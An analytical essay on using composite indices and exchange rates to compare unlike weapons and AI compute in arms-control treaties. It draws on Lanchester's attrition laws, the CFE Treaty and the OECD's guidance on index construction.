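# Single measures for unlike weapons and AI systems in arms control

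## What a composite index is and what a treaty would use it for

Arms control sets political or legal limits on the forces states hold, or on how and where they deploy them. A composite index is a single number computed by a fixed formula from several measured features of a weapon or force. Negotiators look for one when two states want equal or limited forces but have different mixes of weapons. If one side has more tanks and the other has more aircraft, negotiators cannot tell whether the forces are equal by counting only tanks or only aircraft.

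The difficulty is old. In 1929 American and British officials sought a "yardstick", a formula to equate cruisers of different size, age and gun calibre. From 1973 to 1989 NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact held talks on reducing their forces in central Europe but reached no agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a lexicon from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, traces the stalemate to disputes over whether to reduce troops only or equipment as well, and whether to cut proportionally or down to proportional ceilings. Proposals to limit artificial intelligence now raise the same problem for computer chips and models.

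Statisticians call a composite index a composite indicator and use it mostly to rank countries on things like competitiveness or technology. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes it as a set of individual indicators compiled into a single index "on the basis of an underlying model". The model matters because the indicators have no natural common unit, so someone has to decide, for example, how a ton of a ship's displacement compares with a year of its age.

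The components of a composite index are the features that enter its formula, such as a warship's tonnage or a chip's speed. Each component has a weight, which is a number that sets how much it counts in the total. The combining rule is the method for turning the components into that total, whether by addition, multiplication or statistical fitting. Together, the weights and the combining rule determine the exchange rate, which is how much of one system counts as equal to one unit of another. If the rule is simple addition, the exchange rate between two weapons is the ratio of their weights, regardless of how many of each a state owns.

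A cap is an agreed upper limit on a measured quantity. Parity is equality between the parties on an agreed measure, and most of the difficulty lies in the choice of measure. Fanning (1994) recounts in *Peace and Disarmament* that the American delegation to the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 wanted parity with Britain at 820,000 tons of capital ships, the class of battleships and carriers. Two fleets of equal tonnage can still differ in guns, speed and age.

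A counting rule is a treaty provision that counts an item as a fixed number, whatever it actually carries or can do. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990, a tank built in 1955 counted the same as one built in 1990 (Lippert 2024, *Military Balancing for Future Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*). In effect, the rule set a one-to-one exchange rate between the old tank and the new.

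Verification is how one party checks that another keeps within a limit. According to *Coming to Terms with Security*, states relied mostly on trust before the Second World War. Since then they have increasingly monitored one another, either unilaterally, using what diplomats call national technical means, or through cooperative measures.

### A worked example

Suppose that state A owns 100 units of weapon X and 20 of weapon Y, while state B owns 55 of each. Let one X score one point, and let *w* be the number of X that one Y is worth. If the two states agree to add, their totals are:

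A = 100 + 20*w*

B = 55 + 55*w*

A has 45 more of X and B has 35 more of Y, so A is ahead when 45 is greater than 35*w*, which means *w* is below 45/35, or about 1.29. Above that value, B is ahead.

| Worth of one Y, in units of X | A's total | B's total | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 82.5 | A |
| 1 | 120 | 110 | A |
| about 1.29 | 125.7 | 125.7 | neither |
| 1.5 | 130 | 137.5 | B |
| 2 | 140 | 165 | B |

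In this example, both sides accept the inventories and disagree only about *w*, so inspecting every depot would not settle who is stronger. Counting weapons without weighting them would not settle it either, because a plain count is the row where *w* equals 1, which favours A.

A modest change in the estimate of *w* can also change which state has to disarm. If the two states agree to reduce to the lower total, A must give up ten points, or ten X, at *w* = 1. At *w* = 1.5, B must give up 7.5 points, or five Y.

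Real estimates differ by this much. Lippert proposes a scoring system for European armies in which an ordinary infantry soldier is worth one point, and he concedes that one analyst might give a Russian T-14 tank 105 points and another 125. A force of 1,500 such tanks would then total either 157,500 or 187,500 points. The 30,000-point gap equals 240 tanks even at the higher score.

### Planning, bargaining and binding

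How much such disagreement matters depends on what a government wants the index for. It may want to judge a military balance for its own planning, negotiate towards parity with a rival, or write a cap that binds both sides.

A general staff that scores a rival's forces for its own planning needs nobody's consent. It can run the sum at *w* = 1 and again at *w* = 2, keep both answers, and change its mind next year. It can also include things that no outsider could check. Lippert's formula shows how far this may go:

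T = E × (100 + Em − Es)/100 + P × (100 + Pm − Ps)/100

Here T is the total capability of a state or alliance, E the summed points of all its equipment and P the number of its personnel. The other four terms are percentages that raise or lower those sums, so that good maintenance and supply add to the equipment total and poor training or low morale reduces the personnel total. An army of 100,000 with a bonus of 10 per cent for experience and a deduction of 5 per cent for morale would count as 105,000. Lippert writes that imprecise assessments may be good enough for strategic planning or public communication, but he argues that agreements need more precision because most of them set specific numerical limits.

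Bargaining is a more demanding use, because the other party has its own experts and calculations. Fanning writes that politicians at the interwar naval conferences often had a poor grasp of their admirals' technical arguments, yet had to defend them against critics at home and other powers' experts. An index can help negotiators even if it doesn't appear in the treaty. One trade that Lippert imagines would limit Russia to 1,500 tanks and 200 combat aircraft, and NATO to 700 tanks and 400 aircraft. If both sides' equipment were of similar quality and the trade were even, Russia's 800 extra tanks would balance NATO's 200 extra aircraft, which implies an exchange rate of four tanks to one aircraft. The treaty would need to state only the four ceilings. The negotiators could keep the rate in their notes, and the two delegations could even use different rates.

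Whether such a difference helps or hurts depends on its direction. If A's officers think a Y is worth one X and B's officers think it is worth 1.5, A believes it leads by 120 to 110 and B believes it leads by 137.5 to 130. Both could comfortably sign a freeze on present forces. If the beliefs are reversed, each side puts a higher value than its rival does on the weapon its rival has more of. A then thinks it trails by 130 to 137.5, B thinks it trails by 110 to 120, and each will ask the other to cut. The reversed case is probably more common. *Coming to Terms with Security* observes that countries usually prefer to limit the arms and activities in which others have an advantage.

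A binding cap stated in points is the most demanding use of an index, because the formula becomes part of the obligation. The two parties can no longer rely on private notes and must write down a single value of *w*. Suppose A and B agree on 1.5 and cap each side at 130 points. A is already exactly at the cap, but B must scrap five Y, even though its own staff may think 1.5 is the wrong value.

The OECD handbook considers a composite indicator justified if it suits its builders' purpose and their peers accept it. For a table of national competitiveness those peers are other statisticians, but for a treaty they include the adversary, who knows before the talks begin which weights would suit it. The handbook also warns that the choice of indicators and weights can be politically disputed, and that people can misuse an index to support a policy they already favour if its construction is not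 transparent. Both dangers are greater in a treaty, because a small difference in the index can change how many weapons a state must destroy.

Inspectors, too, must be able to compute the score. They can count tanks in a depot and, with more effort, tell one model from another, but they have no comparable way to establish that a rival's morale deserves a deduction of 5 per cent rather than 10. Lippert hopes that his method could be used throughout the life of an agreement, with a neutral international organisation monitoring the balance, but he also lists obstacles: listing every relevant piece of equipment is laborious, each score involves subjective judgement, and the parties would likely quarrel over which capabilities to include. These obstacles are tolerable in a planning document, but in a treaty each could lead to an accusation of cheating.

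The parties will also adapt to the formula. Under the cap of 130 points, A may exchange three X for two Y without altering its score. Suppose A's officers come to believe that in battle one Y is really worth two X. They will then retire 99 of their X and build 66 more Y, which leaves them with one X and 86 Y:

1 + (86 × 1.5) = 130 points

The score has not changed and A has broken no rule. By A's own reckoning, though, its strength has risen from 140 (100 + 20 × 2) to 173 (1 + 86 × 2), a gain of about 24 per cent. An error in the weight would only make a planner's estimate less accurate, but in a treaty it gives governments an incentive to build whatever the formula undervalues. Governments can also shift their effort to areas the formula does not cover. *Coming to Terms with Security* records, as one of the standing criticisms of arms limitation, that it may redirect an arms race towards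 areas that no agreement regulates.

This problem gets worse over time, because weapons improve and alliances change while the weights stay fixed. Lippert notes that the CFE Treaty could not adapt to changes after it was signed, and he lists easier adaptation as an advantage of a scoring method. He is right that a formula gives the parties something definite to revise. But any revision of the weights shifts the balance between them, so the side that would lose by it has good reason to refuse.

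### Why the question has returned with AI

No government has so far accepted an international cap on AI, and recent diplomacy has dealt with other matters. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the talks planned for November were about how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. The same article says that an emergency notification mechanism officials had discussed in September was not yet operational. After the two presidents met, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement recorded the agreement (VOA, *US, China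 leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

Researchers have gone further and drafted agreements that contain caps. A cap needs a unit, which is hard to choose when developers differ in their chips, models and training methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary calculations, used to train a model. Its draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

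Other units are available. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposed agreements, notes that a threshold can refer to total operations or to operations per second. Analysts also convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips with the same computing speed. These units are not interchangeable. A thousand chips that each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach 10²⁴ operations in under twelve days, while ten of them would take a little over three years. A cap on total operations would stop both projects at the same point, but a cap on speed could forbid the large cluster and allow the small one.

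Training compute also has the same weakness as an index with frozen weights. Better algorithms and data raise what a model can do with a given amount of compute, so Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their threshold to be more capable, possibly much more, by the time any agreement took effect. They would therefore restrict some AI research as well as training. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on their draft, also includes limits on research that would make the threshold less effective.

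The literature is divided on whether verification is practical. Scher and colleagues think it is, because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expresses more doubt, because international proposals depend on tools such as on-chip meters of computation and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, neither of which engineers have yet built to the standard a treaty would require.

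## Whether unlike weapons can be equal

The example of states A and B treated *w* as a quantity that the two sides estimated differently. A deeper objection to composite indices is that *w* has no true value to estimate. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Two forces are at parity only if their military value is equal.
2. The military value of a weapon depends on the opponent, the mission, the geography and the other forces present.
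3. So no number attached to the weapon alone can state its military value, and a sum of such numbers cannot show that two forces are at parity.

The General Board, the US Navy's panel of senior advisers, objected to the 1929 cruiser yardstick on such grounds. Philosophers would call the weapons incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured in a common unit.

### What a weapon's value depends on

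Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. Lippert points out that in the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, aircraft built to win air superiority had little use once the enemy had no aircraft to fly. They would matter a great deal against an enemy with a working air force. Terrain and the other weapons present also matter. Allen (1992), in *Situational Force Scoring*, describes a method for adjusting the strength of infantry, armour and artillery for terrain and type of engagement, because the effectiveness of each depends on the mix of weapons on both sides.

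If weapons depend on one another in this way, one service is hard to weigh apart from the rest. Governments argued over this point in the 1920s. The Otago Daily Times' *Armaments Question* (1926) reports that the League of Nations' Disarmament Commission backed the French view that land, naval and air armaments were interchangeable and formed a single problem. The Americans wanted to deal with navies separately.

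Still, some comparisons hold in almost any setting. Lippert contrasts the American M1A1 tank with a Soviet-designed T-72 that had thinner armour, a poorer targeting system and no thermal sights, differences that proved decisive in the Gulf War of 1991. A change of setting would rarely if ever make that T-72 the better tank, but it would change how much better the M1A1 is, and an index has to put a number on that difference.

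### Lanchester's two laws

The mathematics of attrition shows how far "how much better" can vary. The British engineer F. W. Lanchester, in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), modelled a battle between a Blue force of *b* units and a Red force of *r* units. (A letter in the journal *Operations Research*, *The Fiske Model of Warfare*, credits the American naval officer Bradley Fiske with anticipating his main result in a prize essay of 1905.)

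Lanchester first assumed that every soldier can aim at an individual enemy. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are firing and how effective they are. If M is the quality of a Blue unit and N the quality of a Red one, the forces shrink at these rates:

d*b*/d*t* = −N*r*

d*r*/d*t* = −M*b*

He counted two forces as equal if they lose the same proportion of their strength in the same time, so that neither gains on the other. That requires N*r*/*b* = M*b*/*r*, or:

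M*b*² = N*r*²

Under Lanchester's square law, the strength of a force is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force both delivers more fire and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In one of his examples, 1,000 men fight an equally good force of 1,000 that has split into two halves. They lose about 134 men destroying the first half and about 159 more destroying the second.

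He then changed one assumption. At long range, or against troops hidden behind a ridge, soldiers fire at an area and not at a person. The number they hit now also depends on how many enemies are in the area, so each rate of loss must include the size of the force under fire:

d*b*/d*t* = −*c*N*rb*

d*r*/d*t* = −*c*M*br*

Here *c* is a constant. The two forces now shrink in the same proportion when M*b* = N*r*, which is the linear law. A larger force still fires more, but it also presents more targets, so it loses the second advantage of numbers.

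Take 100 units of quality 4 and 200 units of quality 1:

| | 100 units of quality 4 | 200 units of quality 1 | Worth of one better unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 4 × 100² = 40,000 | 1 × 200² = 40,000 | 2 ordinary units |
| Linear law | 4 × 100 = 400 | 1 × 200 = 200 | 4 ordinary units |

The forces are equal under one law and differ by two to one under the other. An additive index is still mathematically possible. Lanchester proposed measuring a mixed fleet by adding the square roots of its ships' strengths and squaring the sum, which in effect gives each ship a weight equal to the square root of its quality. But the correct weight in the table is 2 in one kind of fighting and 4 in the other, and the parties to a treaty must choose one.

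The gap between the two laws widens as the difference in quality grows. Lanchester supposed that a machine-gunner does as much damage in a given time as 16 riflemen. Under the linear law he is worth 16 riflemen, but under the square law he is worth only four, because the enemy aims at him alone the fire it would otherwise spread over four men, and he survives a quarter as long.

Lanchester illustrated this with 100 machine-gunners and 1,200 riflemen. At long range, the riflemen lose 16 men for every machine-gunner they hit, so they run out first. If the riflemen advance until both sides can pick individual targets, they win even if half of them die on the way, because 600² is 360,000 while 16 × 100² is 160,000. An inspector who counted every man and gun could not tell which side was stronger without knowing the distance at which they would fight.

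A plan of battle can matter as much as distance. Before Trafalgar, Nelson drew up a plan for 40 British ships against 46 French and Spanish, although the fleets that met were smaller. In a single general engagement, the square law would have favoured the larger fleet by 2,116 to 1,600. Nelson meant to send 32 ships against half of the enemy line while eight held off the other half. Lanchester scored that plan at 32² + 8² = 1,088 for the British and 23² + 23² = 1,058 for their opponents.

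Lanchester illustrated his models with famous battles but did not test them on casualty records. He conceded that no equation could account for training or morale. He also thought the square law fitted naval war much better than land war, because naval gunners always aim at a particular ship. But he warned that even at sea, one ship may be stronger than another at one range and weaker at another. He accepted the weight of shot a ship could fire per minute as a common measure for battleships with similar guns and armour. A single measure therefore works best when the weapons are very similar, and negotiators have the least need for one in that case.

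### Weapons that beat one another in a circle

In Lanchester's models, each kind of fighting has a correct exchange rate, but in other cases no set of scores is correct, even if both sides agree on the result of every encounter.

One fighter might be able to destroy two strike aircraft, one strike aircraft two anti-aircraft missile batteries, and one missile battery two fighters. Scores that reflected these results would have to rate a fighter at twice a strike aircraft, a strike aircraft at twice a battery, and a battery at twice a fighter. A fighter would then have to score eight times as much as itself, which is possible only if its score is zero. Ranking the three without numbers also fails, because whichever weapon is ranked first loses to one of the others. Mathematicians call such a relation non-transitive.

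A cap in points would work badly if missile batteries beat fighters, strike aircraft beat missile batteries, and fighters beat strike aircraft. If each weapon counted as one point and each state could hold 90 points, a state facing 90 fighters would do best to build 90 missile batteries. Its rival would then switch to strike aircraft, and the first state would respond with fighters. Both would stay within the cap, but the advantage would go to whichever state had rebuilt its forces most recently.

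The example is invented, and real weapons may seldom form such a neat circle. Lippert's remark about air-superiority aircraft shows only the weaker point that a weapon's value depends on the enemy. States also tend to hold a mix of weapons, which protects them against a rival that specialises. Even so, the circle means that no one can promise that enough research would find the right weights for every set of weapons.

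### Whether the conclusion follows

The second premise is largely sound, but the conclusion does not quite follow from it, because an analyst can attach a number to a weapon in a stated situation. The American military historian Trevor Dupuy built combat models on that principle. The Dupuy Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (2018) explains that these models calculate relative combat power by scoring the weapons, aggregating the scores for each force and adjusting for the situation. Historians can do this for a battle whose circumstances they know, but two rivals negotiating a treaty would first have to agree on the war they might fight, and each has reason to hide its plans.

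Lanchester answered people who thought it ridiculous to calculate anything about war by observing that they still counted ships and soldiers, and that counting is also mathematics. He compared them to someone who trusts a weighing machine but refuses to correct for the known inequality of its arms. If the argument from context rules out a weighted index, it also rules out a plain count, because a count is an index in which every weight is one. *Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, from the German foreign-policy institute DGAP, makes a similar criticism of the CFE Treaty's counting rules.

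Ben-Haim (2018), in *WEI-WUV for Assessing Force Effectiveness*, asks how wrong a US Army index can be before it misleads anyone. The index multiplies the number of each weapon by expert weights and adds the results, the same approach that produced the Cold War's division scores. He accepts that nobody can calibrate such an index without knowing the circumstances of a future war. He also quotes a 1988 complaint from the US Congressional Budget Office that the method leaves out strategy, manoeuvre and terrain, and treats every additional weapon as equally useful.

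A ranking may still survive large errors. If two forces have scores E₁ and E₂, with E₁ the larger, the error that Ben-Haim's method can tolerate before the order might change is:

*h* = (E₁ − E₂)/(E₁ + E₂)

Here *h* is a fraction of the average of the two scores. For scores of 200 and 100 it is one third, so each score could be wrong by 50 points before it was unclear which was higher. For scores of 105 and 95 it is 5 per cent, or 5 points.

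When the scores are equal, *h* is zero. A planner choosing between two forces with very different scores can put some trust in a crude index, but negotiators who want parity bring the scores together, and then any error may put one side ahead. If each score is accurate to within 5 per cent, the true gap is at most about 10 per cent, which may be too small to tempt anyone to attack. Ben-Haim's analysis supports using an index for rough equality provided that the errors are small, but critics of the weights deny that they are.

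### An exchange rate as a price

Defenders of an index can reject the first premise and accept the rest of the argument above. The buyer and seller of a house need only a price that both prefer to no sale, even if they disagree about what the house is truly worth. They can find such a price because the buyer values the house more than the seller does. On this view, a treaty needs only an exchange rate that both sides accept. Lippert takes this position when he says that his scoring method is meant to find combinations of forces that the parties could agree to reduce or limit, not to predict the outcome of a war.

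The example of states A and B shows how far this reply works. In the case where A's officers value each Y at 1.5 X and B's officers value it at 1 X, each side thinks it is behind. Suppose they agree that A will scrap 50 X and B will scrap 40 Y, a rate of 1.25 X for each Y.

| | A's forces | B's forces | By A's estimate | By B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 X, 20 Y | 55 X, 55 Y | A trails by 130 to 137.5 | B trails by 110 to 120 |
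| After | 50 X, 20 Y | 55 X, 15 Y | A leads by 80 to 77.5 | level at 70 |

Neither side now thinks it is behind. Nobody believes that 1.25 is the true value of a Y, but any rate between 1 and 1.5 would have improved each side's position by its own estimate. Every gain in relative strength for one side would be a loss for the other only if they agreed exactly on *w*. Disagreement about military value can therefore make a bargain possible, even though it looked like the main obstacle.

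This matters because governments care so much about relative strength. A writer in The Spectator (1929) observed that the powers were sometimes willing to reduce their forces in absolute terms but firmly opposed any reduction relative to other powers. A swap of the kind in the table does not require either side to accept a relative reduction.

Some writers think such trades are possible today. PONARS Eurasia's *The Current US Russia Arms Control Impasse* argues that the United States has less interest in nuclear capability than Russia does, and proposes swaps between different types of asset in one negotiation. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, urges the United States to explore agreements with asymmetric terms. Divide-and-choose schemes go further by letting each side value the weapons for itself.

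The comparison with a market is limited because a house seller who dislikes one offer can wait for another buyer, while A and B can bargain only with each other. B wants a rate close to 1.5 and A wants one close to 1, so both have reason to misstate what they believe, and they may fail to reach a deal that would help them both.

### When the price stays fixed

A more serious difference is how long a price has to hold. A house buyer pays once, and the next buyer can offer a different price, but parties to a treaty may have to keep the same exchange rate for a decade or more while technology and military plans change.

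In the example, a new missile might raise the value of a Y to three X a few years after the swap, and both general staffs might agree on the new value. A's remaining forces would then be worth 50 + (20 × 3) = 110 points and B's 55 + (15 × 3) = 100. B would have given up 40 Y, by then worth 120 X, in return for A scrapping 50 X. If neither side had scrapped anything, B would be ahead by 220 to 160.

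Judgements of how weapons compare can change soon after a treaty is signed. The CFE Treaty counted an M1A1 and a T-72 as one tank each, and within a few months of its signature the Gulf War had shown how different they could be. A country's plans can change too. PONARS Eurasia expects Russia to emphasise nuclear arms only until it has modernised its conventional forces, so an exchange rate between weapons that suited Moscow when it signed might not suit it later.

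The damage depends on how the parties use the rate. If they use it once, to set the size of a swap, the loser ends up with forces that suit it less well than it had hoped. If they write it into a points cap, either government can also exploit the outdated rate, as A did under the 130-point cap.

This rejoinder limits the price reply but does not restore the original argument, because it concerns how long a rate will stay acceptable and presupposes that an acceptable rate can exist. It also applies to plain counts, since their one-to-one rates go out of date too. An agreement based on an exchange rate should therefore be short-term, or should set a date for revising the rate before anyone knows who will gain from the revision.

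### Three meanings of "equal"

Both sides of this debate use "equal" in more than one sense. One sense is equal combat power, where each force would have an even chance of winning a specified battle. Lanchester's equations define equality this way, and the first premise relies on the same definition.

Another is equal security, which means that states are equally able to protect themselves. Equal forces do not guarantee it. In *Variables Affecting Central-Region Stability*, a study of the proposals for the CFE Treaty, Davis, Howe and colleagues (1989) of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, concluded that no single measure of capability was adequate. They also found that parity across Europe as a whole could still leave NATO badly outnumbered in Germany and its neighbours if the Warsaw Pact mobilised faster.

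Their example gives each alliance the equivalent of 18 American armoured divisions for the central front. If the Pact attacked with a temporary advantage of 1.5 to 1, it could concentrate its forces to outnumber the defenders by three or four to one in three or four corps-sized sectors. With equal forces in the theatre, it could do so in only one or two. The analysts based this partly on preliminary simulations, but the reasoning does not depend on exact figures, because an attacker can choose where to concentrate and the defender needs time to respond. They therefore recommended "dynamic parity", which takes account of how quickly each side can bring forces into the region.

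Security does not require equal forces. Davis and colleagues note that the United States is overwhelmingly stronger than Canada, yet a military crisis between them is very unlikely. An agreement that made their armies equal would make neither country much safer.

The remaining sense is politically acceptable equality, which means each government can defend the bargain at home as even. This depends on the numbers the public can see. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Soviet leaders in the 1960s refused to sign an agreement that would formalize an American advantage in the number of weapons, especially after what they saw as their humiliation in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Davis and colleagues warn that visible differences between forces can dominate domestic politics whether or not they are important. They cite the "missile gap" that alarmed Americans in 1960 as a difference that was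 not real.

The Spectator's *The Crux of the Matter* (1929) objected to letting such feelings decide the question. It compared security to a burglar-proof door, which an engineer should judge, rather than the nervous old lady who lives behind it. The comparison is fair for security itself, but a legislature that has to ratify a treaty is like the householder, and it can reject the treaty even if experts consider it safe.

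An exchange rate that works as a price is meant to achieve this last kind of equality. It brings equal security only if both governments have judged their own needs correctly, including how fast a rival could mobilise and where it could attack. To claim equal combat power as well, the parties would have to specify the battle they had in mind.

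## Choosing the weights and combining the parts

Two governments that treat an exchange rate as something to negotiate still need a formula that applies it. If their forces contained only X and Y, they could negotiate *w* directly. But real forces contain dozens of weapon types, each with several relevant features, and negotiators cannot bargain over every pair. They have to decide what to include, how to scale it, how much weight to give each part and how to combine the parts. Any of these decisions can change which side scores higher.

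### From raw features to a common scale

The handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre divides building an index into ten steps. In the first four, the builder states what the index should measure, selects the components, fills gaps in the data and studies how the components relate to one another. The fifth step, normalisation, puts the components on a common scale, and the sixth weights and combines them. In the last four, the builder tests the result, breaks it down into its parts, compares it with other measures and presents it.

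The choice of components affects the weights. If a tank index gives engine power and top speed a weight of 0.2 each, mobility has an effective weight of 0.4. A high correlation between two components suggests double counting but does not prove it. In an OECD example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but an index builder could reasonably argue that they measure different things.

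Normalisation can change an exchange rate without anyone noticing. A common method, min–max scaling, gives the lowest value in the data a score of 0 and the highest a score of 1:

scaled value = (value − minimum)/(maximum − minimum)

Suppose an index of aircraft gives equal weight to payload, which runs from 2 to 10 tonnes, and range, which runs from 1,000 to 5,000 kilometres. One extra tonne raises the scaled payload by 1/8, and 500 extra kilometres raise the scaled range by the same amount, so a tonne is worth 500 kilometres. If someone adds a bomber that carries 34 tonnes, the gap between the smallest and largest payloads grows from 8 tonnes to 32. A tonne is then worth only 125 kilometres for every aircraft in the index, even though the weights are still equal.

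A treaty can avoid this by writing fixed minimum and maximum values into its text. It can also divide every value by the value for one reference item, as analysts do when they measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents.

### Three combining rules

The simplest rule is the weighted sum. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the scaled components and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, the score is:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

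The weighted geometric mean multiplies the components instead and uses the weights, which must add up to one, as powers:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

With two components of equal weight, this is the square root of their product. States A and B from the earlier example show how much the choice matters:

| Rule, with equal weights | A (100 X, 20 Y) | B (55 X, 55 Y) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 120 | 110 | A |
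| Geometric mean | 44.7 | 55 | B |

Both rows use the same inventories and weights. A has more weapons in total, but the geometric mean lowers its score because it has so few Y.

The geometric mean would also shift the two sides' argument from how many X a Y is worth to what the powers should be. If they counted every Y as two units, both scores would rise by the same proportion and B would still lead. The ranking would depend on the powers, with B leading whenever the power on Y is more than about 0.37.

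A fitted latent score rests on a different idea. The builder assumes that one hidden quantity, such as a general ability, lies behind many observed results, and estimates it from them. In the version that the OECD describes, the result *y* on test *q* is:

y_q = α_q + β_q(θ + ε_q)

Here θ is the hidden ability, α_q is the result that an average system would get, β_q is how strongly results on that test respond to ability, and ε_q is random error. The builder estimates α, β and the variance of the error, σ², from everyone's results, which takes at least three tests. Each result is then rescaled to (y_q − α_q)/β_q, and the estimate of θ is the sum of these rescaled results, each multiplied by the weight:

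k_q = (1/σ_q²)/(1 + Σ 1/σ²)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the tests. Tests with less random error count more. With error variances of 0.25, 1 and 1, the weights are 4/7, 1/7 and 1/7, and a system with rescaled results of 1, 2 and 0 would score 6/7, or about 0.86. The weights do not reflect the importance of what a test measures, so a test of something trivial will dominate the score if its results contain little error.

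### What a party would build under each rule

Each rule rests on an assumption about substitution, the extent to which more of one component can make up for less of another. Under a weighted sum, components substitute at a constant rate, as in A's three-for-two exchange under the 130-point cap.

Under the geometric mean, the rate depends on what a state already has. With equal weights, one more Y adds as much to the score as x/y more X, where x and y are the numbers the state holds. For A that is 100/20, or five X, and for B it is one. The OECD illustrates the effect with two countries that score 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6 on four indicators. Their sums are equal, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If the first country raises one of its lowest scores from 1 to 2, its geometric mean rises by 19 per cent, while a one-point gain raises the second country's by only 4 per cent. A government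 that wants a better ranking therefore has a reason to work on its weakest area.

The geometric mean discourages neglect in a ranking, but under a cap it would reward the most lopsided arsenals, because states would then want low scores. Suppose the treaty limits each side to a geometric mean of 55, which is B's present score. The product of X and Y may then be at most 3,025, so a state could hold 55 of each, or 605 X and five Y. If it scrapped its last Y, its score would be zero and it could legally own any number of X.

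Other rules would push states towards balanced forces. If the score were the square root of x² + y² and the cap were 100, a state could hold 100 of X alone or 70 each of X and Y. The effect on safety depends on whether mixed forces are more dangerous than specialised ones.

A latent score is a weighted sum of rescaled results, so its rates of substitution are also constant. In the example with weights of 4/7, 1/7 and 1/7, a party that wanted to stay under a cap would try to do badly on the first test, because each point lost there lowers the score four times as much as a point lost on another test.

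### Where the weights come from

The OECD tested how much the source of the weights matters, using a United Nations index of technological achievement with eight indicators and 23 countries. Exports of high- and medium-technology goods had a weight of 6 per cent under factor analysis, a statistical method, and 21 per cent when experts compared the indicators in pairs. Finland came first, alone or tied, under all five methods, while South Korea ranged from second to sixth.

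Weights for weapons usually come from expert panels. In one procedure, each expert distributes 100 points among the components, and the builder of the measure averages the results. In another, experts compare the components two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. Eight components require 28 comparisons. Seven would be enough to fix the weights, but the extra ones expose inconsistencies, such as an expert ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. The OECD treats such circles as human error, but they may be correct for weapons that beat one another in a circle, and the procedure would then average away a real feature of combat.

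Anyone who uses expert weights assumes that the experts know the subject and have no stake in the answer. A military staff may know the subject, but experts appointed by rival governments will hardly be neutral. Individual weights can also be hard to justify. In the US Army index that Ben-Haim examines, an M1 tank scores about 123 points and an AH-64 attack helicopter about 193, so the helicopter counts as nearly 1.6 tanks. Ben-Haim asks why the AH-64 is rated 1.77 within its category when the older AH-1S is rated 1.00, and notes that other professionals might plausibly choose differently.

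Cost is a flawed basis for weights, although it seems more objective. The economist Martin Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, points out that gross domestic product is a composite index with market prices as weights. He considers those weights defensible for measuring national income if markets are competitive and undistorted. Weapons markets seldom meet that condition, because governments buy from a few suppliers, often only one. Cost weights also assume that a weapon's usefulness is proportional to its cost, so an expensive weapon that works badly would still add a lot to a country's measured strength. The same tank may cost far more to build in one country than in another, so the parties would have to choose whose prices to use.

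Results from combat or simulation come closer to military value. An analyst can vary the number of weapons on each side until the two forces do equally well, then use the ratio as the exchange rate between the weapons. Ravallion similarly suggests that if the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index is meant to promote growth, a statistical model of how its components affect growth could help set the weights. Economists can look for that effect in many countries over many years. Wars between modern armies are rare, so military analysts rely more on simulations and have to assume that the next war will resemble the one in the model. The weights can change with the kind of fighting, as in Lanchester's example, where a machine-gunner was worth four riflemen in one kind and sixteen in another.

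Most composite indicators use equal weights. The OECD cautions that this may disguise the lack of an empirical basis for the weights, and that the result depends on how the builder groups the components. If an index lists three types of aircraft and one type of tank, aircraft get three quarters of the total weight. But equal weights have a diplomatic advantage, because a government can explain them to its legislature in a sentence.

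Statistical fit derives the weights from patterns in the data. It assumes that all the components are imperfect measures of the same thing, and the latent model above also assumes that their errors are unrelated. Ravallion doubts that the second assumption always holds, and warns against using such methods when the components measure distinct things. That warning applies to most arsenals. A state may have many tanks and few submarines because it has a long land border and a short coast, and neither number is an imperfect measure of general military ability. It is more plausible that a set of similar tests taken by many AI models all measure the same thing.

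Another method, which the OECD calls "benefit of the doubt", lets each country use the weights that suit it best. In the technology example, Finland, Sweden and the United States all came first this way. No government could complain of unfair treatment. But under a cap, each would choose the weights that made its own forces look smallest, and the parties would no longer have a common unit.

For a treaty, expert judgement and simulation are better starting points because they are meant to estimate military value. Cost measures what a government paid, and statistical fit measures how consistent a set of results is. But rival delegations will accept a simulation only if both can inspect its assumptions and run it themselves, which would require them to share information about their weapons.

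### The trade-offs an index hides

Ravallion mainly objects that index builders often impose tradeoffs that neither they nor their readers have examined. He calls an index a "mashup" if its producer can choose the variables and weights with little constraint except what data exist. Readers see the ranking and perhaps the headline weights, but seldom how much of one component makes up for losing a unit of another.

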